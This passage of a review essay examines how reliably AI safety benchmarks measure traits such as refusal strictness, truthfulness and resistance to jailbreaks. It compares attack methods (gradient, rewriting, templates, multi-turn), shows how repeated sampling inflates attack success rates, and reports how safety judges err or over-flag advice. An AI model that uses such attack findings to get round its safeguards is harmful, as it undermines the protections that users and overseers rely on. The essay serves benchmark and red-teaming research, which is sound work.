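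Some factors are more vulnerable to this objection than others. Contextual harm looks the weakest, since its two benchmarks share a scorer and have little obvious content in common. Truthfulness is less vulnerable because its two benchmarks correlate at 0.52 despite using different scorers. Refusal strictness is probably real, given the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But the negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard does not rule out a judge effect, because a judge that counts hedged answers as refusals would raise a hedging model's score on HarmBench and lower it on OR-Bench-Hard. The classifier might also explain why Do-Not-Answer separates from the other refusal tests.

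Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that measurement error makes their correlations conservative. Random error does weaken correlations, but a scorer that consistently rates certain phrasing higher can raise them.

Their repeated runs give some idea of the random part. A typical model's results changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. The researchers describe the Do-Not-Answer classifier as stable and the TruthfulQA scorer as sensitive to its threshold, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. Random service changes and item difficulty also contribute. If the changes are independent across items, they add a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points to a model's Do-Not-Answer score and 1.2 points to its TruthfulQA score. These changes matter a great deal for single items but much less for the benchmark totals used to derive the three factors.

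HarmBench shows signs of a more systematic error. It was the only one of the eight benchmarks where adding a minimum pass rate for each item improved the AIC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that the judge may be lenient on some items, so even very compliant models sometimes pass them.

A crossed design would settle much of this. Researchers could score every benchmark except TruthfulQA, whose answers cannot sensibly be scored by looking for refusals, in three ways: by phrase matching, by a classifier and by a language model. That would give 21 columns for the same 134 models. If AdvBench loaded with HarmBench once a language model judged both, the contextual harm factor would be largely a product of phrase matching. If AdvBench still loaded with Health-ORSC under every scorer, the factor would reflect the requests. Ideally each scorer would receive a fresh set of responses, because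 scores based on the same responses also share the random variation in those responses.

### The same questions in two formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) comes closest to such a crossed design for response formats. In one experiment, five models answered 220 questions from five benchmarks, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the open-ended ones. With two ways of running each model, this produced 4,400 responses.

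Models scored higher on the open-ended versions of the safety benchmarks, by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on a test of resisting sycophancy. They scored 9.2 points lower on the open-ended version of MMLU, the knowledge test. A control set of factual questions about AI showed a gap of one point, but it had only ten items, so the margin of error runs from −16 to +15 points.

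The gaps combine the effects of format and scoring because both changed together. Gringras attributes them to the whole measuring procedure and does not claim that the models became safer. On BBQ, for example, the gap was largest where the text contains the answer. The multiple-choice key requires the correct person, but a judge looking for bias may accept any unbiased answer.

For the factor structure, it matters more how the gaps vary between models:

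| Model | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, open-ended | BBQ, multiple choice | BBQ, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |

The sycophancy gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, enough to swap the top two models. The MMLU gap was between 7 and 11 points for every model, so changing the format would alter MMLU's correlations with other tests much less than sycophancy's. On open-ended BBQ, no model failed more than three of its 120 responses, which leaves almost no differences between models to correlate.

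These four columns make a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. Rank correlations are 0.80 between the two sycophancy formats and 0.79 between the two BBQ formats. Sycophancy and BBQ correlate at −0.10 when both are multiple choice and 0.53 when both are open-ended. The two correlations that cross both trait and format are 0.53 and 0.00. The matrix meets all of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, which mildly supports the idea that the tests measure traits. But with five models, unrelated scores can correlate at up to 0.88 by chance, so the matrix is mainly an example of what a larger study should calculate.

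### Benchmarks, scaffolds and reliability

The main part of the study by Gringras was much larger and preregistered. It tested six models on BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy test and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, and analysed 60,112 scored responses. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work into several calls. ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer before the first copy revises it. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, sends them to separate workers and combines the results.

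ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3, partly because it inadvertently changed the question format. Map-reduce included the answer options in the final call but almost never passed them to the workers. When Gringras gave the workers the options on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so the missing options cannot be the whole explanation.

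Map-reduce also changed the order of the models. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4 rose by 18.8. The rank correlation between direct and map-reduce scores for the five models tested was only 0.5, and the spread between the best and worst shrank from 38 to 16 points. (Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to build the testing software, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when Gringras excluded it.)

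Gringras then divided the variance in the pass/fail results among its sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remaining variation between responses | 77.6% |

The paper emphasises that benchmark choice explains 15.1% of the variance, about 33 times as much as the scaffold does, but this comparison is largely irrelevant to factor analysis. The 15.1% mostly reflects differences in benchmark difficulty, and standardising the scores removes it. Correlations between benchmarks depend on the variance components that involve the model. Among these, consistent differences between models account for 1.5% of the variance, slightly less than the 1.9% from differences that change with the benchmark.

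A generalizability coefficient turns these comparisons into a reliability for the average score. It estimates how much of the variance in models' averages would persist if researchers drew new benchmarks and scaffolds from the same general pool:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mbs}}{n_b n_s}}$$

The variance $\sigma^2_m$ measures consistent differences between models, and the other terms measure differences that depend on the benchmark, the scaffold or their combination. The numbers of benchmarks and scaffolds, $n_b$ and $n_s$, are both 4 here, counting direct answering as a scaffold. Gringras obtained a $G$ of 0.251. The consistent differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the differences due to the particular benchmarks and scaffolds have one of about 4.5 points.

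The 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from useless to quite reliable. The calculation used only five models, because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results. The estimate depends heavily on analytic choices. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and it was zero before Gringras excluded faulty records. Using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise $G$ to an estimated 0.51, but narrowing the interval would require more models.

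### Keyword rules against language-model judges

Two scorers can agree often by chance when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

An earlier version of Gringras's study detected refusals with keyword rules. Across 11,622 responses, the keyword labels agreed with a language-model judge's labels at a kappa of only 0.35. Using the keyword rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. One apparent drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6.

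This low agreement casts more doubt on the contextual harm factor, since both of its benchmarks score responses by matching set phrases. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks use different phrase lists and scaffolds produce long responses that keyword rules easily misclassify. But it shows that phrase matching and language-model judging can give substantially different results for the same responses.

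Two language-model judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed much better on a sample of the refusal data, with a kappa of 0.86. In a third check, GPT-5.2 rescored about 50 responses from each benchmark. Its kappa with the original labels was above 0.9 for BBQ and TruthfulQA and 0.78 for sycophancy, but only 0.49 for the XSTest and OR-Bench mixture. For the first three benchmarks, the original scorer only had to find the chosen option, while scoring refusal required a judgement.

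Answer extraction can also introduce errors. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras's program mistook the pronoun "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" for the answer option I. One system tended to write full sentences, while another gave single letters. Fixing the error reduced the gap between their scores from 48 points to 15. An error like this could easily produce a factor, since it affects a model's score on every test that uses the same program.

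### Where judges disagree

How well judges agree depends on what they are judging. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six language-model judges the same responses and asked six yes/no questions about each. One set of 300 requests concerned matters such as financial advice and automated hiring decisions. Another set of 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The table shows agreement in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa for any number of judges:

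| Question | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

For advice, the judges gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, which is no more often than expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. This disagreement seems to reflect a difference in policy more than a misreading of the responses. The figure for refusal in the same column is hard to interpret because the judges agreed on 99.8% of cases and almost none were refusals.

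Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same when the response was reworded. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched 98.9% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.13 because nearly all of them were "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched less often, 84.8% of the time, but had an alpha of 0.65. Some rewordings made a recommendation more enthusiastic or more cautious, so a changed verdict was not always a mistake.

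All the responses came from a single model, GPT-4o-mini. The study therefore cannot show whether different judges would rank models differently, which is what affects correlations between benchmarks. Judges that disagree only in overall strictness could still produce similar rankings. But a benchmark of financial advice probably contains more judge-specific variation than one about violence, and this could make the two look like separate traits. (The judges' agreement also varies with language.)

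### Responses to attacks

Jailbreaks and other attacks often produce strange or half-compliant text, which is harder to label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. The labeled responses came from four open models under five methods of prompting, including plain requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful hardly helped. For one judge, JailJudge, the AUC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

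These figures understate how accurate the judges are in an ordinary evaluation. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. If these difficult cases make up a fifth of all responses, a judge that is right on 57% of them and 95% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 87%. But the judges are near chance on the difficult cases, and these can decide which of two fairly safe models ranks higher.

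Judge error rates also differed between models. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. If such differences recur across benchmarks, a shared judge will create correlations between the benchmarks' scores.

Using several judges removes only some of this error, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge was typically right less than a third of the time when the other three were all wrong. If their errors were independent, a judge's accuracy would not depend on whether the others were wrong. Averaging the scores of two or more language models, as HELM Safety does, reduces the errors specific to one judge but not those they share.

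### A consistent judge can still measure the wrong thing

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treated the judge as the instrument to be tested. Seven language models rated summaries, conversations and images, with no safety tasks among them. Each judge used four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The statistical model was a form of IRT for ratings:

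$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)$$

Here $Y_{pj}$ is the rating of piece $j$ under instructions $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the quality the judge perceives in that piece under all four versions of the instructions. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ and the thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ can change with the instructions.

Choi and colleagues derived two measures from this model. Prompt consistency measures how much the link between perceived quality and ratings varies across the four versions, and 0.10 or less is acceptable. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and should be at least 0.70. No judge met both standards on every task. When rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 on consistency and 0.90 on reliability. The smaller GPT-4o-mini was nearly as reliable, at 0.89, but scored 0.60 on consistency,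 so trivial edits to its instructions affected its ratings far more.

The judges' ratings of images were highly reliable, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. The judges apparently distinguished the images consistently using something other than what people meant by quality. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording, but could not ensure that a judge measured what it was meant to measure.

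A reliable but mistaken judge is a bigger problem for factor analysis than a noisy one, because a stable preference can produce a strong factor. Petrova and Burden's study is particularly vulnerable because it used only one judge. If every behaviour score loaded 0.4 on the judge's general impression of a model, that alone would account for 0.16 of the average correlation of 0.54. Explaining the whole average would require loadings of about 0.73, which seems unlikely. Rescoring the conversations with a different language model would give a first estimate of the judge's effect, but human ratings of a sample would be needed to detect preferences that both judges share.

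## Are ordinary behaviour and behaviour under attack separate traits?

A safety benchmark can present a harmful request plainly or add a deliberate attempt to overcome the model's refusal, such as a role-play frame or an encoding. Suites often report the two results separately. For example, aiXamine, by Deniz and colleagues, has separate services for harmful requests, harmless requests and jailbreaks. Treating behaviour in the two conditions as separate traits is justified only if models rank differently in them by more than measurement noise would explain.

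Noise weakens correlations, so two scores that measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.9, would correlate at 0.9, not 1. An observed correlation of 0.8 would imply an underlying correlation of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, so the scores would measure two closely related traits.

A fair test also uses the same requests in both conditions, because a change of topic can also change how models rank. In aiXamine, the plain tests and the jailbreak tests use different prompts. HarmBench's contextual requests can't be used to test this either, because they add a scenario rather than an attack.

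### AgentHarm and the jailbreak test

The best-documented correlation is between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test. Wang and colleagues put it at 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge scores, as mentioned earlier, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm gives an agent 44 harmful tasks directly, while the jailbreak test wraps 50 forbidden requests in attack templates.

Both scores are precise, with split-half reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97. Two tests this reliable would correlate at about 0.97 if they measured a single trait. The observed correlation is 0.72, or about 0.75 after correcting for noise, which suggests two related traits. But the interval reaches 0.97, so a single trait remains possible, and a correlation at the lower end would mean that the two have little in common.

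The result also depends on which models could complete AgentHarm. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of values for them. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but its interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90 when both models received a safety score of 0.90.

A failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe in AgentHarm, so incompetence could explain some of the agreement. Counting refusals instead lowered the correlation only to 0.67. AgentHarm scores also had almost no correlation with over-refusal in XSTest (−0.01 across 17 models), which is weak evidence that the safer models don't simply refuse everything.

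Wang and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.72 as agreement between two measures of harmful compliance. That seems right, but the tests differ in their requests, tool use and scoring, as well as in whether they include an attack. Any of these differences could have kept the correlation below 1.

### The same requests with and without an attack

A study from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, is better designed to answer this question. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave 39 openly available models 1,200 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with every attack in a fixed set applied to each. The same language-model judge labelled both sets of responses. On average, it labelled 79.9% of responses acceptable for the plain requests and 60.1% under attack.

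On MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades, and no model did better. A fall in the average doesn't show whether the models' ranking changed. If every model lost exactly 20 points, the two scores would correlate perfectly. The published grades don't show whether the ranking changed either, because they are anonymous and the bands are wide. "Good" covers anything from 7.7% to 23.1% unacceptable responses.

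Goel and colleagues treat safety and jailbreak resistance as independent because a system can be strong in one without the other. This is a choice about grading, and correlating the 39 pairs of scores would test whether the two are independent. They also suggest that it points to independence when an attack turns some bad responses good as well as some good ones bad. But chance variation between runs and mistakes by the judge would also change responses in both directions.

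*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with and without five kinds of attack and reports that the safety rankings changed substantially. The Llama models looked robust on plain requests, but their failure rates rose several-fold or more under attack. The Claude models remained robust, and some of their failure rates fell. This is the most direct report of a change in order. However, a tenfold increase in failures can be small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 0.2% to 2%, and models that are nearly tied on plain requests will easily change places.

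### Why the gap is a poor measure

MLCommons's headline figure is the "Resilience Gap", the safe rate on plain requests minus the safe rate under attack. It describes how much an attack costs a given model. As a measure of a trait on which models differ, it has a weakness that psychologists know well. If the two scores have equal variance, reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, and a correlation of $r$, the reliability of their difference is

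$$\rho_D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_a+\rho_b) - r}{1-r}$$

With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the gap between the two scores has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half of its variation is noise. This is because subtraction removes most of what the scores share but keeps the errors of both. If both scores measured a single trait, their correlation would be 0.9 and the gap would have a reliability of zero.

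Large prompt sets make the gap more reliable. With the reliabilities and correlation that Wang and colleagues found, the formula gives the gap a reliability of 0.88. But split-half reliability accounts only for the choice of prompts and treats the set of attacks as fixed. If the gap changes when different attacks are used, its reliability is lower than 0.88.

Measuring the gap in percentage points causes another problem. A fall from 99% to 79% and a fall from 60% to 40% are both gaps of 20 points, but on the bell-curve scale used earlier for refusal rates, the first is a shift of about 1.5 and the second about 0.5. A model that is safe on only 15% of plain requests also cannot have a gap above 15 points, however easily attacks succeed.

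The gap can also carry almost the same information as the attack score. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation across models was 4.5 points for refusal rates on plainly harmful XSTest prompts and 28.5 points for jailbreak scores in their expanded panel. If two scores with those spreads correlated at 0.5, the gap between them would correlate at −0.99 with the attack score. Reporting the two scores side by side avoids all of these problems.

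### Ceilings on plain requests

After adjustment for knowledge scores, AgentHarm correlates at only 0.24 with refusal of XSTest's harmful prompts. The correlation is probably low because of the ceiling on XSTest mentioned earlier, not because AgentHarm, which contains no attacks, is closer to behaviour under attack than to ordinary refusal.

Such ceilings are common. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports safe rates for eight models on AdvBench's plain requests. Six exceed 94%, and the top three are 100%, 99.8% and 99.8%, a difference of about one prompt in 520. Newer prompts don't necessarily remove the ceiling. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00, while the other models range from 0.17 to 0.89. A benchmark of plain requests can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it cannot rank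 the strongest, so it cannot show whether an attack would reorder them.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, looked below the ceiling. A language model generates a response piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. A refusal is therefore only one of many responses it could have produced. Harmful reachability is the total probability of the harmful ones:

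$$H(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,J(x,y)=1} p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is a possible response up to a fixed length, and $J$ equals 1 if a judge labels that response harmful. The full sum has too many terms to compute, so Kapoor and colleagues followed only the most probable continuations at each step.

Four small open models, tested on 100 harmful behaviours, refused every plain request when they gave their most probable response, but their reachability on those requests differed by about two orders of magnitude. It was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for a Mistral model. Under the most damaging of 18 attack templates, it rose to about 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral. Of these three models, Mistral therefore looked worst on plain requests and best under attack. Separate traits would produce this reversal, but three models, two of them from one family, are too few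 to show that the traits are separate.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Kapoor and colleagues also report an ordinary attack success rate, which reached 100% for three of the four models. A behaviour counts as a success if any template produced a harmful response in any of its 100 tries. A model that gives a harmful response 0.2% of the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 1,800 tries. The plain condition had only one try, so some of the contrast between 0% and 100% comes from the number of tries rather than from the attack.

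Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons have this flaw. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

The main example of the first condition is a study that reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries per request and needed only one to succeed, while the older method had one try per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%.

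Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests, 50 times each, with randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Repetition alone can do nearly as well as a sophisticated attack, so the distinction between ordinary behaviour and behaviour under attack depends partly on how many times a request is repeated.

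The number of tries can also change how models rank. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of complying with any harmful request on each try, while another always complies with 5% of harmful requests and never with the rest. Both comply with 5% of requests on one try, but after 50 tries the first has complied at least once with about 92% of them and the second still with only 5%. A study that compares one plain try with 50 attack attempts could therefore find different rankings even if the attacks themselves had no effect.

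The second condition, valid measurement, can fail when the test requests are not harmful. Many of the 160 "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as asking how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests on political activity would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if answered. A high failure rate on such plain requests is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

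It can also fail because of the judge. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of harmful responses and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the expected observed rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

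The formula raises a doubt about MLCommons's results. On a test set of attacked prompts, the benchmark's judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses and missed 17.1% of unacceptable ones. If those rates held for every model, the judge would flag at least 29.7% of each model's responses under attack, apart from sampling error. Yet at least two of the 39 models earned a "Good", which requires fewer than 23.1% violations. So either the judge's error rates must vary between models, or the test set must have been harder than the benchmark. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge falls short of the standard they want for a full release.

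Giving every model the same attacks and the same number of tries meets part of the first condition. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attack combinations from a common pool and estimated the cost of finding one that works across a whole domain, such as cyber attacks. If all 1,000 random attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the estimate is then a lower limit on the cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that the first round covered four leading models, which is too few for a useful correlation with any other measure.

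### Is resistance to attack one trait?

Different attacks may also produce different rankings. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested models on HarmBench with three kinds of attack, each with up to ten queries. One optimises a string of text using the model's internal gradients, one has another language model rewrite the request, and one applies fixed templates. Success rates for five of the models show both agreement and exceptions:

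| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Across the nine models tested against all three attacks, the rank correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.92 between gradient-based attacks and templates, 0.89 between rewriting and templates, and 0.71 between gradient-based attacks and rewriting. The main exception is Qwen3 4B, which resisted gradient-based attacks better than its safety-trained version but resisted rewriting much worse. All three correlations are very imprecise because they are based on only nine models from three families.

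Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure the computation an attacker needs, because a success rate doesn't distinguish a model that fails at once from one that resists for nine queries. But the computation needed also depends on model size. Reaching a 50% success rate with the gradient-based attack took 20 times as much computation for Qwen2.5 7B as for the 0.5B version. Each pass through the larger model requires about 14 times as much computation, so most of that difference reflects size rather than resistance.

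Other results suggest larger disagreements between attacks. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The two success rates differed by 35 points in one direction for Amazon's Nova Lite and by 55 in the other for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with a stable ranking of models. Kini and colleagues found a similar split for stereotyping. Under neutral instructions, models fine-tuned on reasoning traces gave stereotyped responses about as often as the original models (4.5% against 4.9%). They gave them less often than the original models when an attack named a particular group (19.9% against 26.6%) and more often when it did not (6.9% against 1.8%).

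If resistance to attack is a separate trait from ordinary refusal, scores under different attacks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on plain requests. The available correlations between attacks range from 0.71 to 0.92, and the correlation between AgentHarm's plain tasks and the jailbreak test falls within that range, at 0.72. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and only the 0.72 is adjusted for knowledge. It supports reporting the two conditions separately, since a good score on plain requests clearly does not guarantee resistance to attack, but it does not establish that they are separate traits.

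## Does the structure hold across developers and languages?

The factors described so far come from panels of models from many developers, tested mostly in English. Pooling developers can produce a factor that doesn't exist within any single developer's models. Suppose two developers each supply half of the models, and two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each half. If one developer's models score on average two standard deviations higher on both benchmarks, the benchmarks correlate at 0.5 across the whole panel.

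Psychologists look for this problem by testing measurement invariance, which holds when a test relates to its construct in the same way in every group. No published study appears to have tested invariance for a factor solution that covers several safety benchmarks, including the three-factor solution from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The evidence so far comes from single benchmarks and suggests that models rank in roughly the same order across languages, while many individual prompts behave differently.

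### Three levels of invariance

*Position* (2025), which argues that AI systems need their own tests instead of human ones, uses a definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

$$P(X \mid \xi, g) = P(X \mid \xi)$$

Here $X$ is a score, $\xi$ is the trait and $g$ is the group. For anyone who knows a model's trait level, its group gives no further help in predicting its score. To test this, researchers usually let each group have its own version of the factor model:

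$$x_{ij} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}F_i + e_{ij}$$

The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ and the intercept $\nu_{jg}$ can now differ between groups. The intercept is the score on benchmark $j$ that the model predicts when the factor is at zero. Researchers then require more and more of these values to be equal. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, a study of a questionnaire in Poland and the United States, sets out the usual three levels:

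| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks load on which factors | The general structure, but not the scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations between the factors |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels on the factors |

If configural invariance fails, the scores measure different things in different groups, or the groups need different sets of items, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains for a depression questionnaire.

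If a refusal benchmark's score rises by 10 points per unit of strictness for every developer, its loading is equal across developers. If its judge also gives one developer's phrasing 5 extra points, the intercepts differ. The benchmark still ranks each developer's own models correctly, but it scores that one developer's models 5 points too high relative to other developers' models. Leaderboards compare models from different developers, so they need scalar invariance, which requires both equal loadings and equal intercepts.

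Some cross-cultural researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes this dispute and notes that the human survey index behind the benchmark also lacks scalar invariance across countries. The size of a difference in intercepts matters more than whether it is exactly zero, because a small difference may hardly affect the ranking. Some comparisons can therefore still be useful when an invariance test fails.

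### One item, two equally strict models

The same idea applies to single items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups of models matched on the trait still get different results on it. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that scans a network for weaknesses. One developer treats this as hacking, while another allows it as security work. The prompt has a discrimination of 1.5 for both developers' models, but a difficulty of 0 for the first developer's and 1 for the second's. If a model from each developer has an overall strictness of 0, the first developer's model refuses the prompt 50% of the time and the second's refuses it 18% of the time.

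Discrimination can differ too, which psychologists call non-uniform DIF. If it is 2 for one developer's models and 0.5 for the other's, with the same difficulty, the first developer's models refuse more often above that difficulty (88% against 62% at one unit above) and less often below it (12% against 38% at one unit below). A shift in difficulty is like an unequal intercept, and a change in discrimination is like an unequal loading.

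Two groups of models can differ in average safety without any item showing DIF. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507, but no item showed DIF between the two groups after they matched the models on refusal.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, the only two developers with at least eight models in the data. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal level and compared the developers' pass rates within each band. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio per item:

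$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

In band $k$, $A_k$ OpenAI models pass and $B_k$ fail, $C_k$ Anthropic models pass and $D_k$ fail, and $N_k$ is the total number of models. A ratio of 1 means no difference between equally strict models from the two developers. To set the cutoff for flagging an item, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF and took the 95th percentile of the largest test statistic from each set. If no item had DIF, this cutoff would give a 5% chance of flagging any item. A second test used each model's exact level instead of bands.

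| How the models were matched | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by the second test |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for three types of request | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven topics | 2 | 5 |

Matching models on an overall score can itself produce DIF flags when the score combines several traits. For example, two models could each pass 267 of the 398 items, one by passing 90 of the 100 copyright items and 59% of the rest, and the other by passing 50 copyright items and 73% of the rest. Matching would treat them as equally strict, although their pass rates differ on almost every kind of item. If the two patterns were typical of two developers, many items could show DIF. Matching on separate scores for copyright and the rest would remove these flags. The fall from 13 flags to 1 therefore fits the earlier finding that HarmBench needs more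 than one dimension.

In this example, though, the developers do handle copyright differently, and matching by type of request hides the difference. Stewart and colleagues also caution that the narrower scores can absorb real differences between developers in a particular area, because those scores come from the items under test. The few flags that remain in the analysis by topic are mostly about cybercrime, where developers could plausibly have different policies.

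The test can also detect only large differences, because the 11 Anthropic models are split across three bands, with fewer than four per band on average. However, models from one developer resemble one another, which may have inflated the number of flagged items. Even if all 13 flagged items favoured the same developer by 50 percentage points, its HarmBench score would change by only 1.6 points. The flags are therefore better evidence about what HarmBench measures than about bias in its ranking.

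### Removing one developer at a time

A simple check on a whole factor solution is to leave out one developer, repeat the analysis and compare the loadings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* did this with a questionnaire in which models describe themselves. The comparison uses Tucker's congruence coefficient,

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \lambda'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \,\sum_j \lambda'^2_j}}$$

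where $\lambda_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ are an item's loadings in the two analyses. A value of 1 means that the loadings are proportional, and values above about 0.95 usually count as the same factor.

The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each of the 17 repeat analyses left out one developer. In 13 of them, all five factors had a congruence of at least 0.90, but most of the developers left out in those 13 had supplied only one model, so removing them barely changed the data. The three largest developers had supplied three or four models each. The weakest factor had a congruence of 0.84 without Google's models, 0.81 without Anthropic's and 0.61 without OpenAI's. In the OpenAI case, the weakest factor was verbosity. Removing 12% to 16% of a small sample also adds noise, so the drop may not mean that this factor depends on OpenAI's models.

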